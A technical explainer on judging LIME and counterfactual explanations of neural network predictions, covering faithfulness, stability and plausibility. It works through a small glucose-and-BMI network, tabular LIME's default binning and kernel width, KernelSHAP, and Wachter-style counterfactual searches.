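# Evaluating counterfactual and LIME explanations of neural network predictions

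## Predictions, explanations and what makes an explanation good

LIME and counterfactual explanations are two methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. People use them on models too complicated to read directly, such as neural networks, mostly when someone has to act on the prediction, such as a doctor, a loan officer or a rejected loan applicant. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near the case being explained and reports the simple model's coefficients. A counterfactual explanation shows a changed version of the case that would have received a different prediction. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender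 refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have received it if she earned £45,000.

Counterfactual methods and LIME will each return an explanation for almost any prediction, so getting one is little evidence that it is good. Judging whether an explanation is good is harder, and "good" has several meanings.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a class. Most classifiers compute a probability, then compare it with a threshold. People choose the threshold, and 0.5 is the most common choice. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), a hospital study of a network that predicts which ward patients will deteriorate, set the threshold at the 95th percentile of predicted risk. The inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to the other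 form its decision boundary.

The data here are tabular, meaning rows and named columns, with one patient per row. Take just two columns, glucose (*g*) and body mass index (*b*), both in standard deviations from the mean, so that 0 is an average patient and 1.2 is well above average. A small network turns them into a score *z* and then a risk:

*z* = −1 + max(0, *g*) + 2 max(0, *g* + *b* − 1)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

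A risk of 0.5 or more counts as high. The two "max" terms are the neural network's single layer of hidden units. Each passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the first responds only to above-average glucose and the second only when glucose and BMI add up to more than 1. The output unit adds their outputs with weights 1 and 2, subtracts 1 and converts the total into a probability. The network has no medical validity, but it is small enough that readers can check claims about it by hand, which nobody can do with a network of a million weights.

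For a patient with *g* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.6, the hidden units output 1.2 and 0.8, so *z* = −1 + 1.2 + 1.6 = 1.8 and the risk is 0.86, which is high.

The risk equals 0.5 where *z* = 0, and these points form a bent line on a chart of glucose against BMI. This boundary is 3*g* + 2*b* = 3 where glucose lies between 0 and 1, *g* = 1 for patients with below-average BMI, and *g* + *b* = 1.5 for patients with below-average glucose. Every patient with glucose of 1 or more therefore counts as high-risk, however low their BMI.

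Someone with black-box access can only submit inputs, here a glucose and a BMI, and read the model's prediction, here 0.86. LIME needs only this access, which is what "model-agnostic" in its name means, and the same is true of some counterfactual searches. Both methods give local explanations, which account for one patient's prediction rather than the whole model.

### One prediction, explained both ways

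An attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. Both hidden units are active near this patient, so the formula for the score simplifies to *z* = 3*g* + 2*b* − 3. An extra standard deviation of glucose therefore adds 3 to the score, and an extra standard deviation of BMI adds 2. These two numbers are an exact attribution for the score near this patient. On the risk scale, both slopes are multiplied by about 0.12 at this patient, so glucose still counts for one and a half times as much as BMI. LIME estimates such numbers without using the formula.

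"Contribution" can also mean a feature's effect relative to a baseline patient. Integrated Gradients, the attribution method in the hospital study, measures this by averaging the slopes along the path from the baseline to the actual values. With the average patient as baseline, it attributes 2.27 of the score to glucose and only 0.53 to BMI, because the second hidden unit is inactive for the first part of that path. Both pairs of numbers are correct, but they measure different quantities, so comparing two attributions requires knowing which quantity each one represents.

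A counterfactual for the same patient is that if glucose had been 0.5 instead of 1.2, with BMI unchanged, the risk would have been 0.43, which is low.

The attribution shows how much each feature pushes this prediction, and the counterfactual shows what would have had to be different for the other result. The two are easy to confuse, but the attribution, though accurate, doesn't show where the boundary lies. Losing weight alone would not get this patient out of the high-risk group, although she could reasonably conclude that it would, because BMI's slope is two thirds of glucose's. Her glucose alone keeps her above the line. As her BMI falls, the score goes no lower than 0.2 and the risk no lower than 0.55, which is still high.

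### Faithful, stable, plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Stability is how little the explanation changes when someone recomputes it, shifts the input slightly or retrains the model. A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles a case that could occur. A few inputs to the small network show that an explanation can meet any two of these criteria and fail the third.

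| Input | Glucose | BMI | Score *z* | Risk | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.86 | high |
| Lower glucose | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.43 | low |
| Average BMI | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.65 | high |
| Both lower | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.48 | low |
| Extreme glucose | −6 | 0.6 | −1 | 0.27 | low |

Suppose a clinic's software gives every high-risk patient the same explanation, that an average BMI would have made her low-risk. The explanation doesn't vary from run to run, and a person with raised glucose and an average BMI is not unusual. It fails only on faithfulness, because the network would still have given this patient 0.65 if her BMI had been average.

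A second program gives unstable explanations because it picks at random among realistic changes that do switch the class. On Monday it reports that glucose of 0.5 would have been enough. On Tuesday, for the same patient and the same network, it reports glucose of 0.9 and average BMI. Both statements are true and both describe ordinary people, but the patient now has two different accounts of one prediction and no indication that the difference came from a random draw.

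The last row is the implausible one. If mean glucose were 120 mg/dl and the standard deviation 30, a standardized glucose of −6 would be a concentration of −60 mg/dl, which is impossible. The network does predict low risk at that value, and a program with a fixed rule could return that answer every time.

### Convincing readers is a different achievement

"Plausibility" has a second meaning, and confusing the two has caused some problems. In research on language models, the word usually refers to how convincing people find an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast this with faithfulness, which they describe as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's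 actual reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong, she may be worse off than with no explanation.

An explanation can help people without being faithful, so checking whether explanations help does not test for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg showed this with a thought experiment about a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a classification. The system highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when the classifier is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would contain no information about how the classifier reached its output.

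They concluded from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That seems right for large networks. People can still check an explanation against the model's outputs, as with the table above, because that check doesn't depend on their opinion of the explanation's quality. A reader's sense that an explanation looks right is much weaker evidence. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) pointed out that when an explanation looks odd, a reader cannot tell whether the explanation method has failed or the model has a flaw.

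Jacovi and Goldberg also thought it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so somebody can always find an input where it fails. They proposed asking instead how faithful an explanation is for a given task and region of inputs. In the small network, the explanation "glucose 3, BMI 2" is exact for the patient and her near neighbours. For a patient with the same glucose and a BMI of −0.5, the second hidden unit switches off, leaving slopes of 1 for glucose and 0 for BMI.

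The gap between persuading and describing also appears in newer methods. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, found it in a technique that turns a language model's internal state into English sentences. The technique counts a description as successful if a second network can rebuild the state from it. A description can contain enough information to rebuild the state and still be wrong about what the state does, and fluent English makes readers less likely to suspect the error. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of convincing explanations as an ethical issue, on the grounds that someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision and has not asked to be persuaded.

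Research on counterfactuals mostly uses "plausible" to mean resembling real data. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, defined a plausible counterfactual as one that follows the true distribution of cases in the target class. A counterfactual can meet that standard and still reveal little about the classifier. They used three methods to turn an image of a handwritten nine into one that a network would label seven, and the network gave all three results that label with high probability. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original nine. The only one that looked much like a seven came from a method that relies on a separate model of the data, so its realism may come more from that model than from the classifier.

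Papers still use "plausible" in both senses. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) counts a counterfactual as plausible if its values are not outliers in the data. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which covers the explanations that language models give of their own answers, describes studies that measure plausibility by human ratings or by similarity to human explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues defined the word by human expectations but classed several data-based measures under it. It is safer to use "plausible" only for resemblance to possible cases and to write "plausible to readers" for people's judgement.

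### Who needs explanations, and for what

Developers want to find faults. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it scored 94% on held-out text. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset. They also cited a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. This flaw raises measured accuracy, but an attribution would expose it by listing the ID as a reason. For finding faults, an explanation that looks absurd may be the most valuable kind, provided it is faithful. A method tuned to please readers would tend to hide these faults.

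Clinicians have to weigh an alert against everything else they know about the patient. The 39 nurses and physicians who completed Brown and colleagues' hospital study saw several kinds of explanation for alerts from a network that takes in 55 features over time. In one example, the attribution highlighted the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving about 26 hours after admission. The counterfactual showed that a lower heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen concentration, together with a higher blood pressure, would have brought the predicted risk below the alert threshold. A nurse could compare either explanation with the patient's condition. Neither shows that changing those measurements would make the patient better. The counterfactual describes only how the network's output would change, and turning down the oxygen to match it could seriously harm the patient.

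Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals to help people affected by a decision understand it, challenge it or get a better result next time. In 2017 they argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained no legally binding right to an explanation. Other lawyers disagreed, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that the GDPR does contain such a right.

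The case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her uncreditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it supplied showed that her credit standing was very good. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision works and of its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which means the explanation must be faithful to the calculation it used.

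The judgment gives counterfactuals less support than people sometimes suggest. Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. A national court may therefore accept such information, but the judgment does not oblige companies to provide it, and the passage does not use the word "counterfactual". Still, the description fits a counterfactual better than a bare attribution such as "Glucose 3, BMI 2", which would not tell a patient whether any particular change would have altered her class.

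A company also cannot withhold an explanation merely because it believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets. It must give the information it believes is protected to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right for people significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanations alone fall short of what the GDPR's right to contest a decision requires. The regulation is also under revision. EU member states agreed their negotiating position on amendments in October 2026, and negotiations between the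 EU institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

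## How LIME explains one row of a table

LIME makes up thousands of patients, gets the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to made-up patients who resemble the real one. The meaning of the coefficients depends on how LIME makes up the patients and how it measures resemblance. For tables, the standard software does both in ways a reader might not expect from the word "local".

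### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues defined the explanation of a case *x* as the solution to a minimisation problem:

explanation(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises L(*f*, *g*, π_x) + Ω(*g*)

LIME's notation uses some of the same letters as the small network, with different meanings. Here *g* is a simple model, not glucose, and *z* is a made-up case, not a score.

The function *f* gives the classifier's probability for one class. *G* is a family of models that people can read, such as linear models or shallow decision trees, and *g* is one member of it. The proximity π_x(*z*) is large when the made-up case *z* is close to *x*. L measures how badly *g* approximates *f* near *x*, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is, for instance by the depth of a tree. The local surrogate is the *g* that minimises the sum of L and Ω.

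For L they chose a weighted squared loss:

L = Σ π_x(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

The sum runs over the made-up cases. If the surrogate is wrong by 0.2 on a case with weight 1, that adds 0.04 to the loss, while the same error on a case with weight 0.1 adds 0.004. The surrogate's input is *z*′, a list of zeros and ones that a person can understand, rather than *z* itself. For a text, each entry records whether a particular word is present, even if the classifier's own input is much less readable.

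In the LIME paper's experiments, Ω is zero if *g* has at most *K* non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise, which sets a hard limit of *K* features. Finding the best *K* features exactly is intractable, so LIME first picks *K* features with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

The paper describes two weaknesses of this design. Zeros and ones may not be able to express what the classifier responds to. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent image patches will show that it is responding to the sepia tone. And if *f* bends sharply even close to *x*, there may be no faithful linear model.

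For text and images, LIME creates altered versions of the input by deleting words or greying out patches. Tables have no obvious equivalent, because deleting a patient's glucose value would make it unknown, not zero. The public software therefore has a separate procedure for tables, and most of what follows concerns its default settings.

### From one patient to 5,000

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out mathematically what those defaults compute when every column is numerical.

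LIME first divides each column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. If glucose and BMI are normally distributed and standardized, the cuts fall at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The patient from the small network, with glucose of 1.2 and BMI of 0.6, is in the top bin for glucose and the third bin for BMI. LIME also records the mean and standard deviation of the training data in each bin.

LIME then builds a table of 5,000 rows. The first row holds the patient's actual values. To fill each of the other rows, LIME picks one of the four bins at random for each column, with roughly equal chances. It then draws a value from a normal curve that has the bin's mean and standard deviation and is cut off at the bin's edges. The classifier returns a probability for each row.

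Next LIME converts each row into zeros and ones, which are the surrogate's only inputs. An entry is 1 if the row's value falls in the same bin as the patient's and 0 otherwise, so a made-up patient with glucose of 0.9 and BMI of −0.3 becomes (1, 0). The real patient's row is (1, 1).

The weight of each row is

π = exp(−‖1 − *z*′‖² / 2ν²)

The squared distance ‖1 − *z*′‖² is the number of zeros in *z*′, or the number of columns in which the row is in a different bin from the patient. The kernel width ν sets how quickly the weight falls as that number grows.

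Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the probabilities by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. With 5,000 rows and the default penalty of 1, the result is practically identical to ordinary least squares. By default the software shows at most ten features. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds features one by one, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. For longer lists, it keeps the features with the largest coefficients in a preliminary fit. The user sees a bar chart of the coefficients, with labels such as "glucose > 0.67".

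### The default kernel is very wide

Published accounts give different defaults for ν. Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75*d*), where *d* is the number of columns, but their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), gives 0.75*d*. The LIME package's documentation and code both use 0.75√*d*, so that is the formula to use when reproducing a LIME explanation. For ten columns, the three formulas give 2.74, 7.5 and 2.37.

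A row that differs from the patient in every column has *d* zeros, so that choice gives it a weight of exp(−*d* / 1.125*d*), or 0.41. Because the *d* cancels, the least similar patient LIME can make up counts for 41% as much as the real one, however many columns the table has.

Few of the made-up rows resemble the patient. With two columns, about one made-up row in 16 shares both of her bins. With ten columns, only about one in a million shares all ten, so a table of 5,000 rows will almost certainly contain no match except the patient herself. A typical row differs from hers in seven or eight columns and has a weight of about 0.5. Nearly all the rows have similar weights, so the weighting has very little effect. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) write in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that at this width the method "cannot be regarded as truly local".

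### What the coefficients converge to

Two runs of LIME draw different rows and give slightly different coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients settle down as the number of rows grows, and they found the values on which they settle. The theorem requires that the classifier's output is bounded, which probabilities always are, and that the patient lies within the range of the training data. It also ignores the ridge penalty. With *p* bins per column, the coefficient of column *j* approaches

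β_j = [*p*²*c*² E(π *z*′_j *f*) − *pc* E(π *f*)] / [*c*^*d* (*pc* − 1)]

where E is an average over made-up rows and *c* = 1/*p* + (1 − 1/*p*) e^(−1/2ν²) is the average factor that one column contributes to a row's weight.

The proof's guarantee is of little practical use because it requires more than 50 trillion rows, even for two columns and four bins at the default width. The evidence for the formula at 5,000 rows comes from experiments on linear models with 10 and 20 columns, where the average coefficients over 100 runs matched it.

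When the kernel is wide, every weight is close to 1, *c* is close to 1, and the formula collapses into something readable:

β_j = *p*/(*p* − 1) × (E[*f* | same bin] − E[*f*])

E[*f* | same bin] is the average prediction over rows that share the patient's bin in column *j*, whatever their other columns contain. E[*f*] also includes those rows, so the factor *p*/(*p* − 1) rescales the difference to make the coefficient equal the average prediction in the patient's bin minus the average prediction in the other bins.

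We can work through a version with two bins per feature by hand. Suppose the third column below gives a classifier's average predictions, and the patient has high values for both features.

| Glucose | BMI | Average prediction | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| low | high | 0.20 | 0.275 |
| high | low | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| high | high | 0.90 | 0.825 |

The overall average is 0.425. Rows with high glucose average 0.70, so glucose gets 2 × (0.70 − 0.425) = 0.55. Rows with high BMI average 0.55, so BMI gets 2 × (0.55 − 0.425) = 0.25. The default kernel would change these slightly, to 0.58 and 0.28.

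Neither number describes this patient particularly well. Among people with high glucose, like her, going from low to high BMI adds 0.40 to the prediction. Among people with low glucose, it adds 0.10. LIME's 0.25 is the average of the two. The surrogate is off by 0.075 in all four rows because it can only add up separate effects, and in this classifier the effect of BMI depends on glucose.

So the default coefficient is an average contrast across the whole range of the data, rather than the slope at the patient's values that most people picture in a local linear model.

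### The small network under default settings

The difference can be large. This table gives the small network's average risk in each combination of quartiles, computed by numerical integration over LIME's sampling scheme with normally distributed training data.

| Glucose quartile | BMI lowest | BMI second | BMI third | BMI highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
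| Third | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Highest | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The patient is in the highest quartile for glucose and the third quartile for BMI. With the default kernel, her LIME coefficients settle at 0.43 for glucose and −0.01 for BMI.

A clinician would wrongly conclude from this that BMI does not affect her prediction. The network's slopes at her position are 0.36 per standard deviation for glucose and 0.24 for BMI, and along the bottom row of the table the average risk climbs from 0.59 to 0.96 as BMI rises. LIME computed its contrast correctly, but it compared the third quartile of BMI with the average of the other three, including the highest. It also made this comparison mostly among people with lower glucose than hers, for whom BMI matters only at the top of its range.

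A patient with glucose of 0.7 and BMI of 0.05 would get the same explanation because she falls in the same two bins. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, apart from sampling noise, the coefficients depend only on the bins. But the network gives her a low risk of 0.43, and a small change in her BMI would not affect it, whereas the first patient's risk is high and sensitive to BMI.

### Settings that change the answer

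Narrowing the kernel can reverse a coefficient's sign. In the small network, the BMI coefficient is slightly negative at the default width of 1.06, crosses zero at about 0.85 and reaches +0.05 at 0.4, because a narrower kernel gives more weight to people with high glucose. Garreau and von Luxburg also saw a sign change on real data, for a kernel regression model trained on a table of wine measurements. They called this worrying, since a user who trusts the chart would credit a feature with a positive influence at one width and a negative influence at another. They advised keeping the kernel wide, where the coefficients stop changing. That makes the sign steady but loses locality, as just described, and in this example the steady sign is wrong for the patient. A very narrow kernel doesn't help either, because so few rows keep any weight that the ridge penalty pushes every coefficient towards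 zero.

The number of bins also matters, even for a linear model, which should be the easiest kind for LIME to explain. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a linear model with ten columns, evenly spread training data and a case near the middle of the range. The coefficients were substantial with four bins, but nearly all of them vanished with five, although the model had not changed. An odd number of bins puts the case in the central bin, whose average value equals the average of all the others, so there is no difference for the coefficients to measure.

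LIME's coefficients for a linear model are the model's slopes multiplied by a factor for the patient's bin. *Explaining the Explainer* calls this proportionality good news because it means that LIME finds features the model really uses. But the coefficients don't necessarily rank the features by slope. Suppose one standard deviation of glucose and one of BMI count equally in the model. For a patient in the top glucose quartile and the third BMI quartile, LIME gives about 1.8 times the slope to glucose and 0.4 times the slope to BMI, so glucose looks about four times as important purely because of the quartiles her values fall in.

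*Explaining the Explainer* also shows that a badly chosen kernel width can make an important feature disappear, a result that people quote against LIME. That analysis weighted rows by their distance in the original columns, which the software does not do by default. Under the default weights, the width has no effect on the coefficients of a linear model.

LIME can also generate patients who could not exist, because it draws each column separately and so loses the correlations in the training data. For example, it can combine a systolic pressure from the lowest quartile with a diastolic pressure from the highest, producing a patient whose diastolic pressure is above her systolic, which is physically impossible. The training data contains no such patients, so it gives the classifier no basis for its predictions about them. These rows still have weights of at least 0.41 in the fit, like all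 the others.

LIME has a further problem with decision trees and random forests, which are among the most common models for tabular data. These models divide the input space into boxes and predict one value per box. Suppose a model of two columns predicts 1 in a single cell of LIME's four-by-four grid and 0 everywhere else. For a case in that cell, the wide-kernel formula gives each feature a coefficient of 0.25. Now take a case in the same bin for the first feature but at the far end of the grid for the second. The prediction there is 0 and stays 0 if either feature changes a little, but the first feature still gets 0.25. LIME counts mismatched bins but ignores how far apart they are. Garreau and von Luxburg found this artefact when they trained a tree on a single bump and explained cases far away from it. They expect it to be rarer in tables with many columns, where few cases share bins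 in this way.

Their analysis also found that LIME gets some things right. A column the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each column, each coefficient depends only on its own column's function. These properties help a developer looking for a leaked patient ID, because the ID's coefficient will be close to zero if the model ignores it. But a coefficient near zero does not prove that the model ignores a column, since a feature the model uses can land in a bin where its contrast is close to zero, as BMI did above.

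A user who wants something closer to slopes can switch off binning. The software then draws values around each column's average, so the user also needs to turn on `sample_around_instance`, which centres the draws on the patient and has no effect while binning is on. The kernel width needs lowering too. Garreau and von Luxburg cite work by Agarwal and colleagues showing that LIME without binning comes close to gradient-based explanations, which report slopes directly.

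### Variants of LIME

Dozens of researchers have tried to fix LIME. *LIME Framework Overview* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) sorts the problems they address into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Most proposals keep the linear surrogate and change the made-up data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 13 earlier variants, nine of which still fit some kind of linear model. DLIME, for instance, replaces the random rows with a fixed choice based on clustering the data. MPS-LIME tries to respect the dependencies between features, which addresses the problem of impossible patients. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances closeness of fit against stability.

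Bouyahia and Kalogeratos changed the surrogate in their method, NDT-LIME. It trains an ordinary decision tree on the weighted rows and then rewrites the tree as a neural network with two hidden layers. The first layer has one unit for each split in the tree, and the second has one for each leaf. This network gives the same predictions as the tree. The method then replaces each yes-or-no split with a smooth curve, tanh(γ*u*), where *u* is the distance from the threshold and γ sets how sharp the split is. Gradient descent adjusts the thresholds and leaf values to reduce the same weighted squared error that LIME uses. In a demonstration on two columns of wine data, smoothing the tree without this adjustment ruined the decision boundary.

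A tree can represent BMI mattering more when glucose is high, which no sum of separate effects can. NDT-LIME fits the classifier more closely than linear LIME on seven of the eight datasets in the paper, but its explanations agree somewhat less between runs and are somewhat harder to read. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a user can still trace a path from root to leaf and read it as a rule, but a smooth split sends part of every case down each branch, so the path does not fully determine the prediction.

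Shrestha and colleagues changed both the sampling and the weighting. Their method, HF-LIME, creates each row by moving a random distance in a random direction from the patient. Shorter distances are more likely, in line with the kernel, so all the rows lie in a ball around the patient and none needs a weight. This directly addresses the shortage of neighbours. It can still produce impossible patients, because every direction is equally likely, including those in which real patients never differ. A small ball limits how far the made-up rows can be from the patient.

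HF-LIME fits its surrogate with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). The surrogate is a sum of hinge functions such as max(0, glucose − *t*) and max(0, *t* − glucose), each flat on one side of a threshold *t* and sloping on the other, with products of hinges for interactions. This form suits networks like the small one in this report, whose first hidden unit, max(0, glucose), is a hinge. In the paper's tests, HF-LIME matched the classifiers more closely than LIME did.

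Turning the hinges back into one number per feature is harder. HF-LIME adds up the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature. As published, the sum treats hinges that are active at the patient the same as hinges that are flat there, and hinges that rise with the feature the same as hinges that fall. A surrogate can therefore approximate the classifier closely while the bar chart drawn from it is misleading. Reporting the surrogate's slope at the patient would avoid this.

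### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, closely resembles LIME in that it also makes up rows and fits a weighted linear model to the classifier's predictions. Garreau and von Luxburg identify two differences. KernelSHAP does not put values into bins, and its weights do not measure closeness to the patient. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that the coefficients approach Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and a feature's share is its average effect on the prediction when it joins every possible group of the other features.

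For a linear model, KernelSHAP gives each feature its slope times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. In the example with equal slopes, the patient with glucose of 1.2 and BMI of 0.6 gets 1.2 times the slope for glucose and 0.6 times the slope for BMI, a ratio of two to one, compared with about four to one from LIME. KernelSHAP's numbers also add up to the difference between her prediction and the average prediction. LIME's generally don't, because everyone in the same bins gets the same coefficients whatever the model predicts for them.

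## How a counterfactual is found

A counterfactual method searches for a single input that the classifier puts in the other class and that differs as little as possible from the original, whereas LIME fits a formula to thousands of predictions. There is no obvious way to measure the difference between two inputs in a table that mixes blood pressures, ages and occupations, so whoever sets up the search has to choose a distance. That choice often determines which features appear in the explanation.

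### The objective of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

Wachter and colleagues wrote the search as a minimisation that resembles training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes:

minimise λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′) over *x*′, while raising λ

Here *x* is the original case, *x*′ is the candidate, *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the candidate, and *y*′ is the desired output. The first term penalises any difference between *f*(*x*′) and *y*′. The second, *d*, penalises distance between *x*′ and *x*. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

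The patient with glucose of 1.2 and BMI of 0.6 shows why λ has to rise. The small network's score *f* is 1.8 for her, and the target is 0, the boundary. Lowering her glucose by *t* reduces the score to 1.8 − 3*t*. If *d* is the total change, the objective is λ(1.8 − 3*t*)² + *t*, and at its minimum the score is 1/(6λ) above the target. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increases the drop in glucose from 0.54 to 0.594 and reduces the remaining score from 0.17 to 0.017. If λ is below about 0.09, the objective is lowest when glucose doesn't change. No finite λ brings the score exactly to 0, so the procedure is to solve, raise λ and solve again until the score is close enough to the target.

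Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, which requires the model's gradients and not just its predictions. Gradient descent can settle in a minimum that isn't the lowest, so they started each search from several random points and kept the best result. They suggested offering the other results as alternative explanations.

For *d* they recommended the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes, with each change divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

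*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*_k − *x*′_k| / MAD_k

The MAD is the median distance of a column's values from the column's median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the MAD is 1 while the standard deviation is 39, so a single extreme value hardly affects the MAD. Dividing a change by the MAD makes it count for less in columns where people differ a lot. If more than half the people share one value in a column, the MAD is zero, so the formula can't divide by it and the software needs a substitute.

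### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tried three distances on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 20 units and 941 weights. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the predicted score to be 0, the average.

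The table shows the answers for a black student with a GPA of 3.3, an LSAT score of 28.0 and a predicted score of −0.77.

| Distance | Race free to vary: GPA, LSAT, race | Race held at 0 or 1: GPA, LSAT, race |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean, original units | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| Squared Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| L1, scaled by MAD | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

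When distance is measured in the original units, a one-point change in LSAT score counts as much as a one-point change in GPA, although LSAT scores span a far wider range. The search therefore barely changes the LSAT score. After scaling, the search mainly changes the LSAT score instead, and with the L1 distance it leaves all five students' GPAs unchanged.

Race came out at −0.3 or 0.4 because gradient descent treats it as a continuous number, and the network can compute a prediction for any number. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running each search twice, once with race held at 0 and once with it held at 1, and keeping the closer counterfactual. Capping race between 0 and 1 would have removed the negative values but not the fractions. With the unscaled distance, however, the fix led to impossible GPAs of 5.3 for this student, 8.4 for another and −1.6 for a third. The number of searches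 also doubles with each yes-or-no column, so a table with ten such columns would need 1,024.

When the search fixes race at each of its two values in turn, the L1 explanation for this black student is that her predicted score would be average if her LSAT were 33.5 and she were white. The other black student's explanation also changes her race, while those of the three white students mention only the LSAT. All five explanations come from the same network, which does use race. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction depends on race, but that the lack of such a change is not evidence that the prediction is independent of race.

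The positive half of that conclusion holds only if the search makes no unnecessary changes, but real searches make many. In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method with L1 distance and ran it on eight-layer networks trained on a credit table with 23 columns. The median counterfactual changed 20 features, and they could undo nine or ten of those changes while keeping the new class. Before concluding that a change of race mattered, an auditor should restore the original race and check whether the model still predicts the new class.

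### L1 and Euclidean distance on the small network

The L1 distance produces short explanations because it adds up the sizes of the changes, counting a unit of each feature equally. The patient's score has to fall by 1.8. Near her, changing glucose by one unit changes the score by 3, and changing BMI by one unit changes it by 2. The smallest total change that works therefore alters only glucose, by 1.8 / 3 = 0.6 units.

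Euclidean distance squares each change, so a small first step in any feature adds almost nothing to the sum, and each further step adds more. The closest counterfactual therefore changes each feature in proportion to its slope. Glucose falls by 1.8 × 3/13, or about 0.42, and BMI by 1.8 × 2/13, or about 0.28.

| Distance minimised | Glucose | BMI | L1 distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
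| L1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Euclidean | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Each counterfactual is the closest by its own distance measure, and the network provides no basis for preferring either. One changes only the patient's glucose, while the other also changes her weight.

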